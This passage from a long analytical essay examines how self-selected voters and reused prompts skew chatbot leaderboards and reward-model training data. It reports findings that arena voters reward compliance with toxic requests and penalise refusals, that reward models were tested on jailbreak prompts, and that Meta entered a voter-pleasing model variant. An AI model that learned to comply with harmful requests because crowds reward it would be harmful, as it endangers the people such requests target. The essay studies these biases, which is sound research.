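If only the prompts are unusual, the correction is fairly simple because the site records them. An analyst can sort the battles by topic and weight each topic by its share in the target population. Someone must first decide those shares, and weighting cannot help with a topic that nobody asked about. The public vote log contains tags instead of prompts, so outsiders can make only a rough correction. Unusual prompts also harm a reward model less than they harm a leaderboard. A reward model scores answers to one prompt at a time, so a shortage of travel questions makes it less reliable on travel without biasing its scores on other topics.

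If the unusual mix of voters is the only problem, an analyst can correct for it by reweighting the votes, which is called post-stratification, provided the site recorded the traits that matter. In the example with two groups, each enthusiast's vote would count as 0.125 votes and each other vote as 4.5, which corrects A's win rate to 47.5%. Uneven weights make the estimate noisier, so the usual formula gives the 500,000 votes an effective sample size of about 123,000. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this formula leaves out any selection bias that remains after weighting. An analyst could therefore report 123,000 when the effective sample size by Meng's definition is closer to 20.

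Reweighting assumes that the voters within each group are typical of that group. A retired person who spends evenings comparing chatbots may not share the tastes of other retired people. The assumption can fail badly, as it did in the vaccine surveys. The US Census Bureau's survey weighted its respondents by age, sex, education and race, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the small Ipsos survey using only age and gender, the main traits in the Facebook survey's weights. The reweighted survey overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11 points in the same period. How the surveys recruited people evidently mattered more than how they weighted them.

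Arenas have mostly not recorded voters' traits, which some newer training methods need. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models under constraints that limit differences between demographic groups, and each comparison must be labeled with those groups. The labels can come from the data, a classifier or a language model's guess based on the prompt. Such a guess would often be poor for arena votes, since a question about a Python error reveals little about the asker's age.

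If people who prefer one answer are more likely to vote than people who prefer the other, weighting the votes by recorded traits can't correct the result. Suppose that among both enthusiasts and everyone else, people who prefer A are twice as likely to vote as people who prefer B, and that A wins 82% of the enthusiasts' votes and 62% of everyone else's. If an analyst weights the two groups by their correct shares of 10% and 90%, A still appears to win 64% of the time, when the true rate is 47.5%. Correcting this requires evidence about the people who did not vote, such as a survey of randomly chosen visitors that nearly all of them answer.

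### What the score does with strong preferences

The score would not measure how much people benefit from an answer even if the crowd were perfectly representative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied preference data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as a voter's identity. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against all the alternatives.

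At the best fit, the formula predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually had. If every pair of answers meets equally often, the answer with the higher average win rate must therefore have the higher score.

This can rank one answer above another that most voters prefer. Suppose 60% of voters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 70% and the fit puts it first. Without C in the comparison, A would come first.

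B may be a reasonable compromise here, since it is nobody's last choice. But the result depends on which other answers are available. On an arena's leaderboard, it depends on which models companies enter and which ones the operators keep.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it is worth an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user, but it loses the vote by 80% to 20%. A reward model would score an answer with the information 1.39 below one without it, and the chatbot would learn to leave it out.

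This would happen even if the voters were a perfect sample of the users. Self-selection matters because it can decide which group has the majority. If half the students in the target population had low incomes but only a fifth of the voters did, the votes would misrepresent both how many people want the information and how much they need it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit, even with unlimited votes. They also found that the standard fit does recover it if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. Departures caused by random mistakes might meet this condition, but those caused by a group that cares strongly about one kind of answer do not. Giving less weight to extreme preferences is not always bad, because catering to people with the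 most extreme views could be dangerous.

The theorem assumes that votes are unlimited, that all pairs are equally common and that each answer can be scored independently. Arena's leaderboard comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since it has many votes per model and the operators correct for uneven pairings. A reward model is further from them because most answers appear in only one battle, so the network must generalise from similar answers. The Borda count is therefore only a rough guide to what a reward model learns from arena votes.

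An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests that hidden differences also matter in practice. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, each paired with one harmful and one safe answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments. A model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, although no raters had been asked to balance the two criteria.

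They also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could take such a drop as a sign that voters disagree for reasons missing from the data, but it would not show which kinds of people never voted.

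### How a few votes can change first place

When two models are nearly tied, their order can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped the models in first and second place, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

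In both votes that decided first place, a version of GPT-4 lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets affect the scores unusually strongly because a vote moves them in proportion to how improbable it was. If the formula gives the favourite a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the votes whose removal would do the most damage to the ranking. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the order. The problem also affects rankings outside chatbots. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games swapped the top two teams in an NBA ranking.

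On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. They thought the expert judges and carefully written questions probably explained the difference from the arena. The number of models may matter at least as much, since MT-bench compares only six and the arena has many more competing for the top places.

The finding means that even a very slight skew in who votes could decide which of two similar models comes first, though it does not show that the arena's voters are unrepresentative.

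### When the skew does no harm

If every group ranks the answers in the same order, the mix of voters doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose enthusiasts prefer A to B 70% of the time and everyone else does 55% of the time. A then wins under any mix of the two groups. The same holds when more than two answers are ranked by average win rate, provided that all pairs are equally common, because an answer's average win rate in the whole crowd is then a weighted average of its win rates in the groups.

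The size of A's lead still depends on who votes, and in this example it could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.85. This doesn't matter to a developer who only picks the higher-scoring of two answers, but it can matter to one who combines the score with something else, such as a length penalty.

Some evidence suggests that rankings can stay the same when the voters change. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner stayed flat in 2024 while voters became much harder to please. But these voters differed in how strict they were, and people can agree on which answers are better while disagreeing about whether any are good enough. A group with different tastes, such as people who want short answers, could change the rankings.

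The vaccine surveys are less reassuring because they show that a biased sample can also get rankings wrong. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of American states by vaccination had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, although the survey's overall estimate was still far too high.

The defence is most convincing when one side wins easily. To reverse a true preference of 52% to 48%, people who prefer the less popular answer need only be about 8% more likely to vote than everyone else. If the true preference were as large as the crowd's 81.2% for GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B, they would have to be more than four times as likely. Self-selection is therefore fairly unlikely to reverse large differences in quality. For close contests, researchers need to know voters' age, country and experience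 with AI so that they can check whether the groups agree.

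## How arena votes differ from the judgments of recruited participants

Researchers who recruit participants can record their age, politics and other traits, and check whether different groups like the same answers. Like arena voters, recruited participants prefer direct, well-formatted answers, but they seem less fond of jokes and an informal tone, and more willing to accept a refusal of a harmful request. The two groups also wrote different prompts and read different answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in preferences comes from the people themselves.

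### HUMAINE, an arena with paid participants

HUMAINE resembles Chatbot Arena in design, but its participants are recruited and paid. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the project and its results. All three work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to a panel of paid participants and so benefits if developers come to distrust data from open websites.

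Prolific paid 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom £9 an hour to compare 28 models. It recruited them to fill 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three American political affiliations and five British ones. The groups overlap, so one person can belong to an age group, an ethnic group and a political group.

Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models, which received the same messages. Participants could judge the models only after three turns. The median conversation had six turns, whereas Chatbot Arena's early conversations averaged 1.3. A language model checked for careless messages, and Prolific removed people who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

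Participants then said which model was better overall and on four narrower questions, including communication style and trust. The 119,890 judgments work out to about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per participant, so a few enthusiasts could not dominate the results the way they might in an arena.

#### Weighting the votes by age, ethnicity and politics

Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model so that a chatbot's strength could vary with the participant:

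strength = s + (u(age) + u(ethnicity) + u(politics)) / √3

Here s is the chatbot's baseline strength, and each u is an adjustment for one of the participant's groups. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on about the same scale as one. If d is the difference between two chatbots' strengths, then

Pr(A wins) = exp(d) / (exp(d) + exp(−d) + ν)

where ν reflects how readily people declare a tie. The fitting procedure keeps an adjustment close to zero unless the votes provide good evidence for it, which prevents a few odd votes in a small group from having much effect. To estimate the population's preference, the researchers replaced each participant's adjustments with averages weighted by census data.

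Suppose a chatbot's rating is adjusted by +0.3 among people aged 18 to 34, 0 among those aged 35 to 54 and −0.3 among those over 54. Its opponent has the same baseline strength and no adjustments. If these groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, the average adjustment is −0.03 and the chatbot wins about 49% of contests, ignoring ties. If they make up 80%, 15% and 5% of a crowd of voters, the average adjustment is about +0.23 and it wins about 56%.

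#### How much the groups disagreed

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models in HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. It also led Chatbot Arena's leaderboard for much of 2025. Many models lower in HUMAINE's ranking were too close to separate.

Age divided participants more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries.

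The groups still agreed about a lot. If an age group's ranking of 28 models were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average difference would be about 9.3 places. Some of the 2.8 places must also be due to chance, because a tiny change in score can move a model past several others with similar scores. But chance affects the ethnic and political rankings in the same way, and they moved only about half as much, so age probably has a real effect.

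This matters for Chatbot Arena because its early voters were probably young. They were probably also mostly male and technically minded, but HUMAINE is less useful for judging the effect of those traits because its analysis leaves out gender and education, and it did not group participants by their experience with AI.

#### Limits of the census weights

The formula assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this using the share of ties. Combinations of two traits differed from the prediction by at most 2.0 percentage points in the United States and 8.5 in the United Kingdom, where some combinations had few participants. This is fairly reassuring about ties, but people who declare ties equally often can still prefer different models.

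Prolific's participants are also volunteers. They joined a panel and chose this study from those on offer, presumably most of them for the money. As in the vaccination surveys, weighting by age can't correct for other ways participants differ from people their age, such as being more comfortable online.

The weights also don't make the prompts typical. A language model classified 71.5% of HUMAINE's conversations as seeking information, 10.5% as personal advice and only 2.4% as technical help. The most common subjects were health and sport. In OpenAI's records, only 24% of ChatGPT messages were requests for information, although the two sets of categories don't match exactly. People paid to chat about anything may well choose a subject to discuss rather than a task they need done, such as writing a letter.

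HUMAINE also provides little evidence about how people judge refusals. On the question about trust, ethics and safety, 65% of judgments were ties, compared with 10% on the question about the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggested that such issues seldom come up in ordinary conversations. They criticised Chatbot Arena for its unrepresentative voters but did not have their own participants judge any of its battles.

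### What arena voters like in an answer

Rankings of models do not show what people liked about the answers. Movva and colleagues studied this directly by looking for features of answers that predict votes, in Chatbot Arena and in datasets from other sources. Four of these datasets are useful for comparison:

- PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations, mostly about values and controversial subjects. Its creators recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, including samples chosen to match the British and American populations.
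- Community Alignment comes from recruited participants in five countries, who received the same instruction as PRISM's to start conversations about values. They also reported their age, gender, education and politics.
- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of paid raters' judgments about which answers are more helpful or less harmful.
- The Reddit dataset uses readers' upvotes on comments written by other people, so it contains no chatbot answers.

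#### Finding the features

Movva and colleagues used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's. Instead of choosing features in advance, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe these differences with 32 features, using only about four for each pair. A feature might be positive when answer A contains more jokes and negative when answer B does.

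The autoencoder's features come without descriptions, so the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature was strong and asked what distinguished the answers. A smaller model then applied the suggested description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if the results correlated with the feature.

For each feature z, they fitted this equation to the votes:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·(length of A − length of B))

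The last term is there because long answers tend to have more headings and lists. Without it, a preference for long answers could look like a preference for formatting. The researchers then converted β into a change in win rate. The table shows the largest effects in the arena data.

| Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
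| Avoids sexual or intimate role play | −14 points | 9% |
| Uses cautious, noncommittal wording | −21 points | 22% |
| Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |

These are correlations, so something else that often accompanies a refusal could account for part of its effect. Still, the features predict arena votes almost as well as a reward model trained on the full text (0.700 against 0.716, where 0.5 is guessing). In HH-RLHF the gap was much larger (0.587 against 0.789), so the features capture much less of what those raters wanted.

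Movva and colleagues removed non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers, such as most programming and mathematics questions. Their findings therefore describe English speakers' tastes in open-ended conversation.

#### Refusals and sexual content

When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusals, they found that one model had usually declined a toxic request and the other had often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied. The researchers called these votes "misaligned" and tested how reversing them affects a reward model.

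The refusal feature seems to cover more than explicit refusals, since a language model found one in only 8.8% of the pairs. Some of the 31 points may therefore reflect annoyance at vague or evasive answers to harmless questions.

The preference for sexual content was just as strong after the researchers removed every pair that contained a refusal, so it does not depend on refusals. Its size is uncertain, because the estimate evidently depends on how the autoencoder divides such content into features. Movva and colleagues also list a very similar feature, producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, which raised the win rate by only 1 point.

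### Where the datasets agree and disagree

Each dataset has its own autoencoder with its own features. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each.

People in all the datasets tended to prefer direct, specific answers and structured formatting. The preference for headings and lists, which critics of the arena often mention, is therefore not unique to arena voters. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points.

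On several other features, preferences in Arena and Reddit were the opposite of those in the three datasets from recruited people. A flippant joke in place of advice raised the win rate in Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. Arena and Reddit are public sites where people take part unpaid and for their own reasons, so one would expect this pattern if self-selection shaped people's tastes.

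The recruited participants did not like evasive answers either. PRISM's participants were 14 points less likely to choose an answer that declined to give an opinion on a controversial subject. HH-RLHF's raters gave the same penalty to answers that expressed uncertainty or avoided the question. But they also gave it to answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, which is where they differ most clearly from arena voters.

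#### A second method

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, started with a list of 40 traits, such as politeness and confidence. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which of two answers showed each trait more, then compared its choices with people's votes. Their score runs from −1 to 1:

score = (2 × agreement − 1) × share of pairs in which the trait applies

In 10,000 English arena battles from mid-2024, voters most favoured structured formatting (score 0.17), length (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Formatting applied in 71% of the pairs, so a score of 0.17 means voters chose the more structured answer in about 62% of those pairs.

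Refusing scored only −0.05, whereas Movva and colleagues found a 31-point effect. The results differ mostly because of how this score measures traits, which always puts rare ones close to zero. Offensiveness, an extreme case, applied in just 70 of the 10,000 pairs and scored 0.005, even though voters chose the more offensive answer in about 87% of those pairs.

Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's participants and arena voters both preferred long, confident and factually correct answers, but only PRISM's participants favoured more polite and less casual language. This matches the finding about informal tone.

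Language models label politeness and casualness inconsistently. When Findeis and colleagues compared several chatbots' answers with GPT-4o's, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.47 for politeness, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers at −0.22. For casual language, the two labellers gave GPT-5.1 Chat 0.03 and 0.63 respectively. Two of the researchers labelled 101 arena pairs by hand, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether politeness was relevant. Movva and colleagues found the same difference in tone between PRISM and the arena with a different labeller, which makes it more believable, but its size is very uncertain.

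### Whether the people explain the difference

Two datasets can contain different preferences even if the same people produced both. Suppose everyone prefers a joking answer to a serious one 60% of the time when the prompt is playful and 30% of the time when it is serious. If 70% of the prompts on one site are playful, the joking answer wins 51% of the votes there. If only 10% are playful on another site, the joking answer wins 33%, and the 18-point gap is due entirely to the different mix of prompts.

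The difference between PRISM and Chatbot Arena could easily arise from the topics people discussed. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where almost anyone would find a flippant joke out of place, while Arena visitors often typed whatever amused them.

#### Different answers

The answers also differ, and people can only express a preference between the answers they see. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, which often differed in whether they would discuss a subject. Community Alignment used a single model to write four answers reflecting different values, so its answers differed more in content and less in style. Both groups of participants received the same instruction, yet Movva and colleagues found quite different features in the two datasets.

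Community Alignment also shows that such results can be misleading. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. For example, one person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got advice about renting or buying second-hand. The participants may have cared about the environment but still wanted their questions answered.

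#### Different tasks and ways of counting

In an arena, the person who judges a refusal is the person whose request the model refused. Someone who asks for erotic fiction will vote for the model that writes it. A participant recruited through Prolific might vote the same way after making the same request, but probably wouldn't make it in a paid study where a company can read the conversation. Arena votes against refusals may therefore reflect who makes such requests more than how unusual the voters' tastes are. This is still self-selection, but an analyst could reduce the skew by giving such prompts less weight.

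HH-RLHF's raters were also instructed to judge some pairs by which answer was less harmful. Chatbot Arena's visitors are never asked to do this. The raters' dislike of dangerous answers is therefore partly a result of their instructions.

Finally, effect sizes are not comparable across datasets. PRISM's participants rated up to four answers at a time, and Movva and colleagues used only the highest-rated and lowest-rated. In the Reddit data, they kept only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Both choices exclude close comparisons, which tends to make preferences look stronger. A preference that changes direction between datasets is therefore better evidence of a real difference than one that only changes in size.

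#### Different people judging the same answers

A fairer test is to have different people judge the same answers to the same prompts. MultiPref, another dataset that Findeis and colleagues analysed, does this with experts and non-experts. It contains newly generated answers to prompts from several collections, including Chatbot Arena and WildChat. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers.

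| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |

These traits are among the five on which the judges differed most, but even these differences are small. If every pair differed in length, the scores in the first row would mean that experts chose the longer answer about 65% of the time and non-experts about 68%. With prompts and answers held constant, expertise changed the strength of people's preferences but not their direction.

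This is some evidence that prompts and answers cause much of the variation between datasets. But it is limited evidence about the arena, because experts and non-experts may both differ from arena visitors in other ways. The answers were also new, so none of the original visitors had voted on them.

Other traits may matter more than expertise. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated how each response feature affected each participant's preferences, assuming that these effects follow a bell curve across participants. Writing in paragraphs instead of lists was by far the most divisive feature. Most participants disliked it, but an estimated 18% preferred it. The preference varied with age, education and gender, traits on which the arena's crowd is probably unusual.

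In Community Alignment, political groups differed significantly on five features and age groups on only one, while in HUMAINE age mattered more than politics. These results do not necessarily conflict. Community Alignment's answers were designed to express different values, so political differences had more chance to appear than in HUMAINE's conversations about health and sport. The number of significant features is also a poor measure of how large the differences are.

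#### A test that would settle more

The graduate students who re-judged battles for the arena's operators saw the same prompts and answers as visitors, but they came from the university that ran the site. No published study seems to have repeated the re-judging with people chosen to match a wider population. Such a study would not need to be large, since about 1,600 independent judgments from each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in how often the groups chose a given kind of answer. HUMAINE collected 15 times that number of comparisons.

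In such a study, recruited participants would be judging answers to other people's questions and could only guess what the askers wanted. Researchers could reduce this problem by also having arena visitors judge answers to the recruits' prompts. If both groups preferred jokes on arena prompts and serious answers on the recruits' prompts, the prompts would explain the gap. If arena visitors preferred jokes on both sets of prompts, differences between the two groups of people would explain it.

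### Style control

Arena's operators have tried to correct for one widely shared taste, the liking for long and heavily formatted answers. In August 2024 they introduced "style control", which adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

Pr(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + γ₄x₄)

The four x values measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each γ measures how strongly one of these differences affects votes. The analyst estimates the γ values and the models' strengths together from the votes. The strengths then predict which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

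Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. If A's answers are longer and the style terms account for 0.25 points of that difference, 0.16 remains. A would then win about 54% of battles between answers of equal length.

When the operators first applied the method, length mattered far more than the other three terms. Small models that wrote long answers, such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

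People may vote for a longer answer because it includes a necessary warning or a second solution. The regression that corrects for length can't distinguish useful length from padding, so it may lower the score of a model that deserved its votes.

Companies can also please voters in ways that these terms don't measure. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the arena that differed from its public release. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts. The arena version's answers were almost always longer (0.97), but they were also more enthusiastic (0.95) and engaged more with the user (0.95). The operators introduced a similar control for sentiment that month.

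These controls don't change who votes, and the analyst still estimates every γ from the same crowd's votes. In the earlier example, answer A won only because enthusiasts cast 80% of the votes. If they liked A for its jokes, and the two answers had the same length and formatting, all the x values would be zero and A would still appear to win 65% of the time instead of 47.5%.

Style control also removes a preference for long answers, which arena voters share with recruited participants. Length scored 0.16 in the arena votes and at least 0.30 with every group of judges in MultiPref, so arena voters may favor long answers less than paid judges do, although the two datasets contain different answers. Arena voters do seem to differ from recruited participants in preferring informality and models that comply with harmful requests, and style control leaves those preferences in the scores.

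## Where the prompts are used again in training and testing

The answers in WildChat came from OpenAI models of 2023 and early 2024. Newer models write better answers, so developers often keep only the prompts. They generate new answers with current models, then use human raters or another language model to judge which new answer is better.

This replaces most of the chain from visitor to recorded preference. If s(x) is the probability that a developer keeps prompt x, the new preference data follows

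Pr(x, a, b, y) ∝ [sum over u of Pr(u) · Pr(x | u)] · s(x) · Pr(a, b | x) · Pr(y | a, b, x)

The developer controls everything outside the brackets, so voters' tastes and their decisions to vote no longer matter. But the sum in brackets still describes who came to the site and what they typed, so the original visitors' self-selection still affects which questions a reward model learns about.

### Training sets built on WildChat

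*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of open chatbots from the Allen Institute for AI, which also helped build WildChat. The team chose WildChat partly for legal reasons. It rejected ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, because those users had never agreed to let anyone train models on their conversations.

The team took 100,000 prompts from WildChat's GPT-4 conversations. For the first stage of training, where the model learns to imitate good answers, the team generally kept GPT-4's original answers. For the preference stage, four models drawn at random from a pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

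Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia built *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of human preferences for training reward models. They took the prompts for its general and scientific questions from WildChat. Two of 17 models answered each prompt, and three to five recruited annotators compared the answers. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on the dataset, and those who judged scientific questions needed a relevant degree.

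Wang and colleagues dropped outlying judgments, and discarded a comparison entirely if even the three closest judgments differed widely. They reasoned that such a task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. This filtering removes careless work, but also evidence that people want different things. It also helps explain the high agreement they report between annotators (0.89, where 1 is perfect).

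*Olmo 3* (2025), about a later family of models from the Allen Institute, describes preference data that nobody judged. For the reasoning models, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer to each prompt and a much smaller Qwen model wrote the rejected one. The table shows how much of each dataset came from WildChat.

| Dataset | WildChat prompts | Share | Source of the answers or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
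| *Tulu 3*, imitation | 100,000 of 939,344 | 10.6% | mostly GPT-4's original answers |
| *Tulu 3*, preferences, largest mixture | at least 110,782 of 334,302 | 33% | GPT-4o's ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | 23,556 of 40,476 | 58% | recruited annotators |
| *Olmo 3*, imitation, small reasoning model | 83,054 of 2,268,468 | 3.7% | answers by DeepSeek R1 |
| *Olmo 3*, preferences, reasoning models | 40,701 of 200,000 | 20% | larger model's answer always preferred |
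| *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning, ordinary chat model | 18,761 of 171,950 | 10.9% | scores from a Qwen model |

Other developers have reused the prompts in bulk. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) collected new answers to WildChat prompts, and 246,750 of these conversations make up about two thirds of its recommended training mixture. With the same prompts, test results varied strongly and unpredictably depending on which model wrote the answers.

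Some developers get the prompts through other developers' datasets. In August 2026, *Puro-2B* trained small models on a data mixture adapted from Tülu 3's that still included WildChat. Prompts that people typed in 2023 and 2024 were still being used to train new models more than two years later. Wang and colleagues list LMSYS-Chat-1M among the prompt sources for a group of preference datasets from late 2023 that includes UltraFeedback and Nectar.

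### How filtering changes the mix

Developers rarely use the prompts as they find them. The Olmo team noticed that WildChat contained a lot of role play. In an intermediate set of 57,819 general prompts, the character Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and Monika 1,243 times. Both are from the visual novel *Doki Doki Literature Club*, as are the next two most frequent characters. This fits the earlier finding that a few hundred people wrote most of WildChat's fiction. The team capped each character at ten appearances, a crude but probably effective way to limit the influence of heavy users.

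For the same stage of training, the team kept only English prompts from WildChat and left out mathematics and code, which it took from other sources. For the imitation stage, it sorted prompts into the categories OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, then removed or thinned out unsuitable ones such as image requests and simple greetings. *Olmo 3* reports that this improved the model's behaviour in an informal test. The team describes using the categories only to remove unwanted topics, though it could also have used them to match ChatGPT's published mix of tasks.

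Many developers also select harder prompts, because a model learns little from questions it already answers well. Before reinforcement learning, the Olmo team had its small reasoning model answer each prompt eight times and dropped prompts on which it succeeded more than 62.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues sampled WildChat by topic and prompt complexity.

Test designers have a similar reason to prefer hard prompts, since easy ones do not separate strong models from weaker ones. Arena-Hard is a test of 500 English prompts that Chatbot Arena's operators chose from their users' questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving among the criteria.

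Such selection changes the mix of topics, because some topics produce more hard prompts than others:

new share of a topic = old share × (share of its prompts that pass / share of all prompts that pass)

Suppose 15% of a site's prompts are about programming, and 60% of these count as hard, compared with 10% of the others. Then 17.5% of all prompts pass a filter for hard prompts, and 51% of those are about programming. Requests for film recommendations would nearly disappear because they need little specialist knowledge. If technically minded visitors were already overrepresented on the site, choosing hard prompts would give them even more influence.

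### The case for using real prompts

The usual alternatives to these prompts are to pay people to write them or have a language model invent them, but the results tend to be short and tidy. Zhao and colleagues found that the average user message in WildChat is 296 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 110 in Dolly, which experts wrote, and 20 in Alpaca, which a language model wrote. A few people who pasted in whole documents raise WildChat's average a lot, so its typical prompt is much shorter.

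Real prompts are also messier. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, and nearly half of the dataset is in languages other than English. Alpaca and Dolly contain only single-turn examples in English. The Olmo team valued the later WildChat release for its ambiguous requests, sudden changes of topic and switches between languages, which a paid writer would probably not think to produce.

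#### The coverage test

Zhao and colleagues' main evidence that WildChat covers other datasets is the test mentioned earlier, in which they trained a copy of one language model (Llama-2 7B) on each dataset and used it to predict the others' prompts. They scored the predictions by

average surprise = −(1/N) · sum of log Pr(each token | the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens, so a lower score means better predictions.

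The WildChat copy beat all the other outside copies on two datasets, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, and came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. This is a good result for WildChat, since the four datasets came from very different sources: volunteers, ChatGPT users, a language model and paid experts.

The test was limited to the first prompt of each conversation and to a version of WildChat that ended in September 2023. Zhao and colleagues trained on 70% of each dataset, so the WildChat copy was probably trained on far more prompts than the Alpaca and Dolly copies, and part of its advantage may come from its larger training set. The comparison also included no sample of ordinary ChatGPT users.

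#### Whether the prompts improve the models

Models trained on WildChat become better at open-ended conversation. When the Tülu team left WildChat out of the imitation stage, the model's average score over all tests fell from 60.1 to 58.9. That is more than chance would explain, because repeating the training with different random seeds changed the average by only about 0.3 points. The largest drop was on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat judged by a language model, where the score fell from 12.4 to 7.5. The safety score rose slightly, from 93.1 to 95.2.

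The Olmo team ran the opposite experiment, starting with a basic mixture of 100,000 examples and adding one kind of data at a time. Adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2, while none of the seven other additions raised it above 6.8. Each addition included new answers as well as new prompts, so the prompts may not account for the whole gain.

To isolate the effect of the prompts, a developer would have to change their source and keep the labelling the same. The Tülu team came close to this when it chose its preference data. It added prompts from different sources to the same starting mixture and, for the results given here, generated and rated the answers in the same way. The average score was 61.59 for the starting mixture alone, 61.76 with new WildChat prompts and 61.83 with prompts from UltraFeedback, a compilation of older datasets.

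These differences are no larger than those between random seeds in the imitation stage, so the source of the extra prompts hardly mattered on these tests. But the starting mixture already contained WildChat prompts, and most of the tests measured knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills. The tests could not show whether a model trained on enthusiasts' questions serves other people worse.

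The number of different prompts seems to matter more than the number of comparisons. The Tülu team expanded a set of 64,000 preference pairs to 383,000 by pairing more answers to the same prompts, and the model was no better on average. Adding new prompts did improve the model. This helps explain why developers keep returning to the few large public collections.

### When the test comes from the same crowd

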